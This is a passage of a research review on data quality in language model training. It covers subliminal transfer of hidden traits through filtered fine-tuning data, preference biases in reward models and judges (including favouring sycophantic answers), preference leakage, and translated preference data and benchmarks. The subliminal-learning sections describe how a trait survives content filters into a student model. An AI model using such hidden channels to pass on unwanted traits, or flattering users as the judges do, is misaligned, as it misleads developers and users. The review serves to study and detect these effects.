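Few instruction datasets consist of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences without changing their meaning. Another model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and they kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. For sentences on unrelated subjects, they also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples and compared it with a version trained on paraphrases generated without a system prompt.

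| Teacher's favourite animal | Original sentences | Change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated to animals | +19.1 |
| Dolphin | Critical of dolphins | +18.1 |
| Eagle | Unrelated to animals | +11.1 |
| Eagle | Critical of eagles | +12.8 |
| Owl | Unrelated to animals | +3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | Unrelated to animals | +2.6 |
| Wolf | Unrelated to animals | +2.1 |

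The preference for dolphins rose almost as much when the student trained on sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." Paraphrases of the same sentences by the ordinary teacher had no significant effect, so repeated mention of dolphins doesn't explain the rise. Softened criticism seems unlikely to explain it either. A second model checked the paraphrases, and the team found that fewer than 0.5% of the accepted ones had weakened or reversed the criticism.

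The evidence has some gaps. Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, no person checked the paraphrases systematically, and the significance tests measure variation between questions, not between training runs. Nief and colleagues found that results with number lists depend heavily on which random set of lists the teacher generates. Blank and colleagues provide some support from another model. A Llama 3.1 8B teacher with a preference for tigers paraphrased Alpaca, and a Llama student picked up the preference even though traces of tigers had been filtered out.

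### Is low-rank adaptation the cause?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices. Their main evidence comes from varying the rank of these matrices. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen2.5 7B named the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
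|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The effect rises and then falls as the rank grows, with a different peak for each animal. It vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). They suggest that a student can imitate the teacher's numbers either by learning which digits are common or by adopting the preference that made them common. At some ranks, training leads the student to adopt the preference.

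Their other experiments show that the effect is fragile. The students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, the wolf student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but in only 12.9% without it. They also switched the added matrices on for some tokens and off for others. Leaving the matrices on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, and switching them off only there nearly eliminated it. With an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the chat template's markers, the only text that training and testing shared. Llama 3.1 showed almost no subliminal learning from number lists at any rank.

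Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in three models. But styles such as pirate speech did transfer under full fine-tuning when they created teachers by adding strong steering vectors for those styles and used 100,000 number lists instead of 10,000. This transfer was weaker than with low-rank adaptation.

Two later results also count against the strongest version of the claim. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents studying the question found the same rise and fall with rank. They then restored the cat preference at rank 128 by training only the early layers, so a high rank alone doesn't prevent transfer.

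Amjith and colleagues give the most direct answer. They trained student copies of Qwen3-VL 8B, a model for text and images, on 100,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. An image generator uses Qwen3-VL 8B to interpret prompts, so they replaced it with the students and entered the prompt "My favorite animal." The share of cat pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points with fully fine-tuned students and by 9.9 points with students trained using low-rank adaptation. The test shows a clear effect without low-rank adaptation, but it doesn't show that full fine-tuning transfers more of the preference, because it used only two fully fine-tuned students and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

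The studies differ in model, measure and amount of data, and the difference in data may matter most. Amjith and colleagues measured how far the students' image representations shifted toward the trait, and got a value nearly seven times as large with 100,000 lists as with 10,000. Nief and colleagues used 10,000. Low-rank adaptation seems to make subliminal learning much easier to produce, but the evidence no longer supports calling it the only cause. The digit experiment had already shown the effect in small networks trained without it.

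Even if Nief and colleagues are right about language models, the effect still matters because low-rank adaptation is common, especially among developers with little money. In their comparison of native and translated data, Chen and colleagues used it at rank 8, the rank at which the cat preference transferred best in the table above. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results with GPT models depend on low-rank adaptation. The dispute also has no bearing on visible traits, or on the biases that Draganov and colleagues passed between model families.

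Many ordinary datasets also carry little risk of subliminal learning because the model trained on the data is different from the one that wrote it. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from the 405B version. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between sizes of Qwen. The risk is greater when a model learns from its own output, as GPT-3 did in Self-Instruct.

### What filtering can and can't remove

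A content filter can remove toxic answers, refusals, very long replies and explicit mentions of a subject, but it can't be relied on to remove a trait carried by the choice of numbers or the wording of an accurate paraphrase, because each record is acceptable by itself. Rewriting the data isn't reliable either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models often acquired the trait from paraphrased versions of biased data.

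Developers can instead score records by their estimated effect on the student. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods that estimate how strongly each token pushes a model toward naming a given animal. When the preference was for dogs, the tenth of tokens that the best method ranked highest affected Qwen2.5 3B as much as the whole dataset did. The same method worked less well for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole records was almost useless except for dogs. Ignoring the tokens on which teachers with different favourite animals would disagree usually worked better, but a developer needs those other teachers to find the tokens. To use the scoring methods, a developer has to know which trait to look for.

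Developers can examine the student instead. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes that low-rank adaptation made to a student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The method worked when the trait was love of a simple subject. When the trait was hatred of a subject, the top words were negative ones such as "coward", and the subject itself ranked far lower.

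Most of these checks are easier, or only possible, when the developer knows which model wrote the data. The developer can then tell whether the teacher shares a base model with the student, test the teacher directly for unwanted traits, and use it to generate the unbiased answers that made the method of Jürß and Liò so much more accurate. The record should include the model's name, exact version and system prompt. In most of the experiments above, the trait came from the system prompt, and the same model without that prompt would have passed every test.

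## What biases enter preference data?

Preference training strengthens whatever sets chosen answers apart from rejected ones, so a model can learn biases in the data. These biases can come from the requests, the answers available for comparison, or the choice between them.

### Three ways to build a preference dataset

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early pipeline for training on human preferences. OpenAI's labellers and the users of its GPT-3 service supplied requests, labellers ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

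UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human labellers to judge answers. Its developers took about 64,000 requests from existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded every answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). To check the grades, the developers trained a reward model on them and tested it on four datasets that people had labelled. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports close agreement with the human choices. However, that agreement is an average, and a reward model can match people on most pairs while having the same bias on all the others.

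Translated preference data is made in two ways. For Okapi, Lai and colleagues translated the requests, had the model they were training answer them, translated the answers back into English, and had ChatGPT rank the English versions. Okapi has 42,000 of these comparisons per language, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still trains on them. ChatGPT saw only the English, so it couldn't penalise unnatural wording in the original answers, and it may have ranked some answers lower because of translation errors. The simpler way is to translate an English pair that has already been labelled and keep the label.

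| Who or what chooses | Bias from the requests | Bias from the answers | Bias from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whatever these labellers or users ask about | Habits shared by the compared models | Taste for length, lists or agreement |
| A model judge | Whatever the source datasets cover | Habits shared by the compared models | The judge's own tastes, including for text like its own |
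| A model judge, after translation into English | English speakers' subjects | Answers to imperfectly translated requests | Blindness to the original wording |
| Nobody anew; the English label stays | English speakers' subjects | Translated wording on both sides | English labellers' standards |

The choice of answers to compare affects what a model learns from preference data, even when the judge is the same. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules for picking the two answers in a pair. A large model labelled the pairs, and the developers trained the same base model on each resulting dataset. Random pairs raised the average score on four tests from 0.506 to 0.552, while another rule raised it to 0.643. About two-thirds of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers. The pairs chosen by that rule were worse than random pairs for training a reward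 model, raising its score on a separate test by 0.100, compared with 0.278.

### What reward models and judges favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied one habit at a time to find out which ones sway a model's choice. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with the user. For each habit, they took 100 English requests and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the habit, then rewrite the exaggerated version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any general effect of rewriting should not favour either. In one pair, a sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list with the same three benefits.

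Three people judged each pair, and their majority view was the human label. The team compared these labels with the choices of four reward models and three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

People liked lists too, so structure is a smaller bias than its figure suggests. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any habit. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance. The judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people and the reward models each chose it in about half. The reward models often chose it in different pairs than people did, so they still disagreed with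 the human majority about 40% of the time.

Some of these conflicts may be milder than they appear. Participants could call a pair a tie, but the measure counts the plain answer as the human preference unless a majority chose the exaggerated one. A model that picked the exaggerated answer in a tied pair would therefore count as wrong.

### Tracing the bias to training data

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs, and they treat the choices in them as human. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five habits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

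The imbalance for jargon is slight, yet jargon produced one of the largest disagreements between models and people. Training may magnify small regularities in the data, or the reward models may have acquired some of the preference for jargon during pretraining. Correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. They also provide no evidence about the three commercial judges, whose training data is secret.

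The team got better evidence by changing the data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given habit and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The models' average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

| Habit | Change in conflict with people (percentage points) |
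|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The data can clearly shift these preferences, but the remedy treats each habit as a fault. It worked where the models favored the habit far more than people did, and overcorrected where they didn't. Someone also has to identify a habit before the remedy can target it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed both the bias and the correction.

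### Judges that favour their own students

A judge model may also favour answers because of where they came from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as the inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the teacher, the model that wrote a student model's training data. The judge and teacher count as related if they are the same model, if one learned from the other or from its output, or if both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

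For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues trained separate students on each set of answers, starting from base models so that earlier post-training could not blur the result. They then had the teachers judge pairs of students against each other. Suppose students A and B learned from models A and B. Let *w* with the subscript A and the superscript B be student A's win rate when model B judges, and let a bar mark the average of the two judges' figures. The leakage score is

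$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A^A-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_B^B-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. A score of zero means the two judges agree on average.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
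|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

In a symmetrical case, the highest score would mean that each judge gave its own student about 69% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 31%. With a gap that wide, which student looks better would depend on the judge.

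Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score in the table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly favoured their own student models over each other's, perhaps because their preferences are similar. The score also measures disagreement between two judges without comparing either to human judgments, so it can't show which judge is further from them.

Other results fit the idea that judges respond to surface features. The smallest students showed the most leakage, possibly because they learn a teacher's format more easily than its substance. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was strongest on subjective questions. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so leakage doesn't seem to depend on recognition.

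The experiment tested evaluation, not the labelling of training data. The same bias would do more lasting harm in labelling, because a judge that labels pairs containing its own students' answers would pass its preferences on to the next model. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that when students act as judges, their preferences also shift towards their teacher's family, so a model's name may not reveal the relationship.

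### Keeping the English label after translation

When developers translate an English preference pair, they assume the better answer stays better. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to put RewardBench into 23 languages for *M-REWARDBENCH*, so they had to check this assumption. They removed tasks that only work in English, such as finding rhymes for *moon*. They then showed native speakers a sample of the translated pairs and asked which answer was better.

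| Language | Agreement with the English label, before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Most of the disagreements concerned safety. The benchmark labelled a refusal as the better response, but the native speaker preferred a helpful answer that was harmful by the benchmark's standard. Gureja and colleagues treated these as labelling errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels. The higher figures may therefore partly reflect annotators accepting the benchmark's rule rather than better translations.

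The rule is debatable in some cases. In one Indonesian request, an anxious person has read that valerian root or kava might help. One answer gives general guidance on preparing them, and the other declines. Readers could reasonably disagree about which answer is better, whether or not culture plays a part.

The check also lacks a comparison with English. If English speakers had relabelled the original pairs, they might also have disagreed with about 15% of the labels, so the first column can't show how much disagreement comes from translation or from local values. In a separate case study of 50 pairs, Indonesian and Spanish speakers on the research team found some choices that reversed the English one, but the benchmark was not designed to measure cultural differences.

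Reward models chose the better answer less often in other languages than in English. General language models acting as judges lost about 3 points of accuracy on average, and models trained specifically on preferences lost more than 8. One reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew; random guessing would score 50%. A developer who used it to label data would get far more wrong labels in Hebrew, even if the requests and answers were equivalent. Translation defects explain part of such losses, since scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google's translations than with NLLB's.

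*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports that newer models do better, with 88.2% for a recent Skywork reward model and 90.8% for the language model Qwen3.6, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the original study.

### Translated answers as the losing side

A preference dataset can also include translation defects on purpose, as examples of what to avoid. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) used NLLB to translate about 50,000 English requests from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations, into 22 languages. Two Cohere models then answered the requests. Command, which was mainly proficient in English, answered in English, and the team machine-translated its answers. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for many languages, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model picked the better answer.

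The reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse one in 91% of pairs. Training on these pairs pushes a model away from translationese, as Dang and colleagues intended. But they also point out that the ranking mostly indicates which answer was translated. A model could predict the winner in nine pairs out of ten by detecting the translation, regardless of whether either answer was correct. This shortcut would pick the wrong answer if the direct answer invented a fact and the translated one didn't.

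The answers in each pair differ in more than translation. The translated answers came from the model that was weaker in these languages, so they could also have lost because of shorter reasoning, plainer style or factual errors. A fairer comparison would have used Command R+ for both answers, one written directly in the target language and the other translated from its own English answer.

The results don't show how much the contrast with translations helped. Dang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model further and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with the original's in 23 languages. They tried two training methods. DPO used the labelled pairs. In RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote new answers during training and the reward model scored them.

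| Method | Training data | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50,000 requests, English only | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| DPO | 50,000 requests, 23 languages | 47.0% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 230,000 requests, 23 languages | 50.2% | 39.0% |
| RLOO | 50,000 requests, 23 languages | 54.0% | 38.0% |

The English pairs contained no translated answers. DPO's lead over the original model grew from 2.7 points to 9.9 when the same number of pairs was spread over 23 languages instead of English alone. The larger lead could come from learning to avoid translationese or from practice in more languages. RLOO never trained on the translated answers and did better still, so the best result didn't depend on them. None of the tests measured natural wording separately.

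Dang and colleagues guarded against preference leakage by using an OpenAI judge instead of the Cohere reward model that had labelled the data. But their requests are still a source of bias because they took them from ShareGPT, which they note draws heavily on users in Western countries.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch between the chosen and rejected answers by using the model being trained to generate both directly in the target language, without translation. The model generates 64 answers to each translated request, and the Skywork reward model, whose preference training was only in English, scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and one scoring close to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one.

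The choice may still carry a bias. When Qwen3.6 judged the results in seven languages, the trained version of Tiny Aya won 55.5% to 66.3% of comparisons with the original. When Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, was the judge, it won only 47.4% to 54.9%. Zhang and colleagues doubt Magistral's ability to judge languages other than English, and Magistral scored lower on M-RewardBench, at 78.9%. Preference leakage could also explain the difference, because the reward model that selected the training answers also comes from the Qwen family. For the larger EuroLLM-9B, both judges favoured the trained version in every language.

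### People's choices are biased too

Replacing the model judge with people removes preference leakage, but not the taste for length and flattery. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied a well-known dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. They estimated the effect of each training pair *d* on a reward model with an influence function:

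$$\mathcal{I}(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(d)$$

The last term is the direction in which the pair pushes the reward model's weights. *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights, and *L*<sub>val</sub> is the loss on a small set of trusted pairs. A positive value means that giving the pair slightly more weight during training would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. If the trusted set contains good, short answers, the most harmful training pairs should be those in which a labeller chose a worse answer because it was longer.

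In their main test, Min and colleagues deliberately changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer replies, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, and checked whether the method could find the changed labels. It separated changed from unchanged labels with a score of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The method therefore works, but this test doesn't measure how common either bias is in the original data.

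Reviewers checked the original labels on two sets of 100 pairs. Among the pairs that the method ranked as most harmful for length bias, they found 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among randomly chosen pairs, they found 13 mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 tied. The random sample better represents the whole dataset, but with only 100 pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The much higher rate among flagged pairs suggests that some labellers rewarded length, although reviewers did not record why a label was wrong.

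Preferences that most labellers share stay in the data, while mistakes that differ from one labeller to the next tend to cancel out. Researchers can identify shared preferences in MultiPref, a 2025 dataset, because it records which of its 227 annotators cast each vote. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed 30,847 of its judgements and found that when one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the votes. Answers with formatting marks such as headings or bullet points won at nearly the same rate.

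Part of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete. The votes alone can't show how much. Ferrara and colleagues describe annotator *k*'s choice with an extra term in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) + \theta_k\delta_1 - r(y_2) - \theta_k\delta_2\big)$$

Here *r* is the answer's true quality, δ is 1 if the answer has the attribute in question and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is annotator *k*'s bias towards the attribute. If we add any constant *c* to the quality of every answer with the attribute and subtract *c* from every annotator's bias, the two changes cancel and every probability stays the same. We can therefore learn from the votes that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but not whether all of them like long answers too much. Collecting more votes from the same kind of people won't solve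 this. Someone has to determine how much the attribute is worth without relying on these votes, for example by consulting judges known to be unbiased.

Preference training can also exaggerate a shared taste. If votes favour an attribute by log-odds of *c*, a model that fits them perfectly with DPO multiplies its odds of choosing an answer with the attribute over the same answer without it by

$$e^{c/\beta},$$

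where β is the constant in the DPO loss. A 73% preference corresponds to a *c* of about 1. At a β of 0.5, which Dang and colleagues used, the odds would rise about sevenfold. At 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues used, they would rise about 22,000-fold. Training normally stops well short of this limit, but the direction is clear. In a simulation where most annotators favoured answers signed with a woman's name, DPO raised the share of such signatures from 50% to 96%.

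Training with DPO on the real MultiPref votes lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 289 to 385 tokens and of Llama 3.1 8B from 310 to 378. It barely changed how often either model used formatting, even though annotators had favoured formatting as strongly as length. The strength of a bias in the labels therefore does not reliably predict its effect on the trained model.

Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates the bias terms during training to keep the model from learning them. It removed about half of the added length. An older correction for length removed 77% to 89%, but the model then tended to favour the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. A method designed for disagreement between annotators removed none of the added length, because nearly all the annotators preferred longer answers.

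### French requests and votes

Few public datasets record how speakers of languages other than English judge answers to their own requests. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest such dataset for French. The French government opened the compar:IA website in October 2024. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or reacts to individual messages before the site reveals the models' names. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, only 1.5% of conversations are in French.

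The requests and choices are native data, which removes two sources of error in translated preference data. The answers still come from models, 104 so far, so if both answers in a comparison sound translated, voters can only favour the less awkward one.

The site's users are also not representative of French speakers. They choose to take part, and many come through schools and universities, which may explain why science and education account for about 32% of the topics. That share could grow, since a national digital-skills programme expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026. Users know that their requests may become public, so they probably hold back confidential work and legal or medical questions. Because the site is French, they may also ask more about French culture there than people do elsewhere.

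Termignon and colleagues list many of the biases found in other human labels. Voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident, full of emojis or faster to arrive, and some may not read both answers. The site doesn't require an account or record voters' age, occupation or region. This makes it easy to use, but nobody can check whether one group drives a result or reweight the votes to match the population.

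Licences also limit how the data can be used. The government publishes it under an open licence, but developers may use answers from proprietary models and some open ones only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. They can train on the French requests, but would need new answers for many of them, and the existing votes don't cover those new answers.

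## Do translated tests give the same picture as tests written in the language?

Chen and colleagues found that native training data clearly outperformed translated data on some tests but barely did on others, so the choice of test partly determines whether a fault in the training data shows up. Many tests in languages other than English are translations. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 public multilingual benchmarks for text generation, only four of which take their material directly from the target languages. A translated test can miss the faults of translated training data because both have the same phrasing and English-centred content.

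A translated test may be reliable for some purposes but not others. It can give a model the wrong score in a language but still rank several models correctly. It can also rank them correctly by their knowledge of exam subjects without predicting which one speakers of the language prefer.

### What the training data and the test share

A Swedish model trained on machine translations might write the literal *Jag njuter av att rita* for "I enjoy drawing". A Swedish reader would notice the awkward phrase, but a multiple-choice exam would not reveal it, because the model only selects answers. If the exam was also machine-translated, the model's familiarity with literal phrasing may even raise its score. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by ChaeHun Park and colleagues that found this effect with questions about images. Models trained on translated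 data adapted to the translation defects, which inflated their scores on tests with the same defects.

Machine translation researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Some of their test sentences had themselves been translated from the language the systems had to translate into. Kreutzer and colleagues recount that this made the task easier and led to false claims that machines had matched human translators.

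Translated tests of knowledge are usually based on the English MMLU exams. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators labelled 50 MMLU questions from each subject, with at least three people judging each question. They marked 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) as culturally sensitive, meaning that the answer requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and African cultures for 1.1%.

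The share of culturally sensitive questions was 68% in the humanities and around 3% in science and mathematics. Every subject counts equally in the sample, but subjects differ in size in MMLU, so the share in MMLU as a whole may not be exactly 28%. The annotators also marked some questions as culturally sensitive because of their wording, including every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, whose instructions refer to moral standards in the United States.

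Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, give an example from another translated test, MKQA, whose 10,000 questions come from English speakers' Google searches. MKQA includes questions about the American series *Modern Family* and *Rick and Morty* but none about Bollywood. A Hindi model trained on translated English data would therefore lose no marks on MKQA for knowing nothing about Bollywood.

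### When translation changes the result of a comparison

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether translated prompts favour one model over another. They took 250 human-written prompts per language from the Aya Evaluation Suite, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and translated each into another language and back (round-trip translation). Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B answered both versions of each prompt, and GPT-4o picked the better of the two models' answers to each version. Aya Expanse's lead is its share of wins minus Gemma's.

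| Translator | Estimated translation quality (0 to 100) | Change in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.7 | +0.02 |
| Command A | 92.8 | +0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.6 | +0.14 |
| NLLB | 90.0 | +0.06 |

Aya's lead grew with every translator, by about 0.07 on average across the four. The team reports an average rise from 0.18 to 0.32, but that increase matches only the result for Aya Expanse 32B. With 250 prompts, chance alone can move the lead in a single language by up to about 0.12 either way, and many of the single-language results were not statistically significant.

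Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse handled flawed prompts better because it had seen more translated text in training. If so, a translated test gives an advantage to models trained on translated data. They didn't test this explanation, and another is possible. By far the largest change came from translations by Aya Expanse 32B, which is in the same model family as the model that benefited, so their wording may have suited that model. Translation quality can't be the whole explanation, since NLLB's translations were only slightly worse but changed the lead less than half as much.

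Translation can also distort conclusions about how to use a model. Several studies had reported that models do better on tasks in other languages when the instructions are in English. In *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that these studies used instructions or test material translated from English. To avoid this, Enomoto and Kim's team listed what each instruction had to contain and had GPT-4 write it separately in each language. GPT-4 then checked that the versions matched, and native speakers made them sound natural. All the test data came from datasets originally collected in the target languages.

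The table shows scores on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For the last column, Bing Translator translated the English instructions.

| Task | English instructions | Instructions written separately in the target language | Instructions translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a simpler one | 40.0 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 32.4 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
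| Classify reviews, with English labels | 89.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Classify reviews, with target-language labels | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

English instructions did better than translated ones on all four tasks, but worse than separately written ones on two. The translated instructions did worse on the word-replacement task partly because the Japanese version left out a number that the English instruction contained. English still had a large lead over the separately written instructions in finding answers in a passage, so translation doesn't explain its whole advantage. The separately written instructions are not fully native data, because GPT-4 wrote the first drafts.

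### Are the scores right?

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 questions in each of 31 languages for *MultiLoKo* to measure how much a score depends on where the questions come from. For each language, they sampled passages from its most visited Wikipedia pages, had annotators rate how local each topic was, and dropped topics known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote questions with one short answer, and two other people answered each question to check it. Professional translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. A model could therefore take two tests in Bengali, for example, one about topics familiar to Bengali speakers and one translated from English.

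The researchers tested 11 models on half of the questions, 250 per language, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Averaged across the models, the local and translated scores differed by almost 15 percentage points in some languages. Individual models showed larger gaps. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions in one language and 14 points higher in another. The order of the languages by difficulty also differed between the two tests. The correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.45 to 0.88, depending on the model, so a developer using the translated test might work on the wrong languages.

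Gaps of this size are too large to be chance. With 250 questions and about a third of the answers correct, random variation in the gap is roughly 8 points either way. But the gap doesn't show how wrong the translated score is, because the two tests contain different questions and one set may be harder. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, which Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute to easier questions rather than to the models being unusually good at Tagalog. There is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of a question about a Swedish singer with that of a question about an American senator.

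Every model's average score fell by 0.4 to 5.8 points when Google Translate replaced the human translators. In individual languages, the drop was as large as 22 points. But scores in Russian, Swedish and Urdu tended to rise, so a developer can't correct for machine translation by adding a fixed number of points.

The origin of the questions may even reverse whether models answer questions about local topics better in the local language or in English. In MultiLoKo, models usually did better in the local language than in English translation, by an average of about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. But when Tanwar and colleagues tested models on 49,280 questions about the leaders, wars, monuments and national parks of nine countries, the models often answered better in English than in the country's main language.

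The two teams tested different models and also gathered their questions differently. Tanwar and colleagues took their facts from lists on the English Wikipedia, wrote the questions in English, and machine-translated them into six other languages. Every fact was therefore available in English, which isn't true of many things people in a country know. Their test covers more countries than most translated tests, but it still draws on what English speakers have written about those countries.

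### Is the ranking right?

The 11 models had the same order on MultiLoKo's local and translated questions. The large differences in single languages largely cancelled out in the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o averaged 34.4, 34.3 and 34.0 on the local questions, and the gaps that Hupkes and Bogoychev report imply averages of about 34.0, 33.7 and 33.6 on the translated ones. The three models' scores are too close to establish an order on either test, while the weakest model averaged 2.5. The result supports using translated questions to compare models across many languages, but not to choose a model for Khmer, because the ranking used the average over all languages.

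Singh and colleagues used the *Global MMLU* labels to compare rankings within languages. They ranked 14 models on all the labelled questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. An average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total, compared with 3.4 models and 3.7 places on the rest. The team concludes that cultural content distorts rankings.

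Some of this contrast follows from the method. Questions without cultural content make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The two parts also cover different subjects. Humanities questions make up 56% of the culturally sensitive part but 10% of the rest, while science and mathematics together make up 3% of the culturally sensitive part and 45% of the rest. A model that is good at history and poor at physics would rank higher on the culturally sensitive questions even if culture had no effect. Both parts also come from the same translated exams, so neither shows how the models would rank on exams written in the language.

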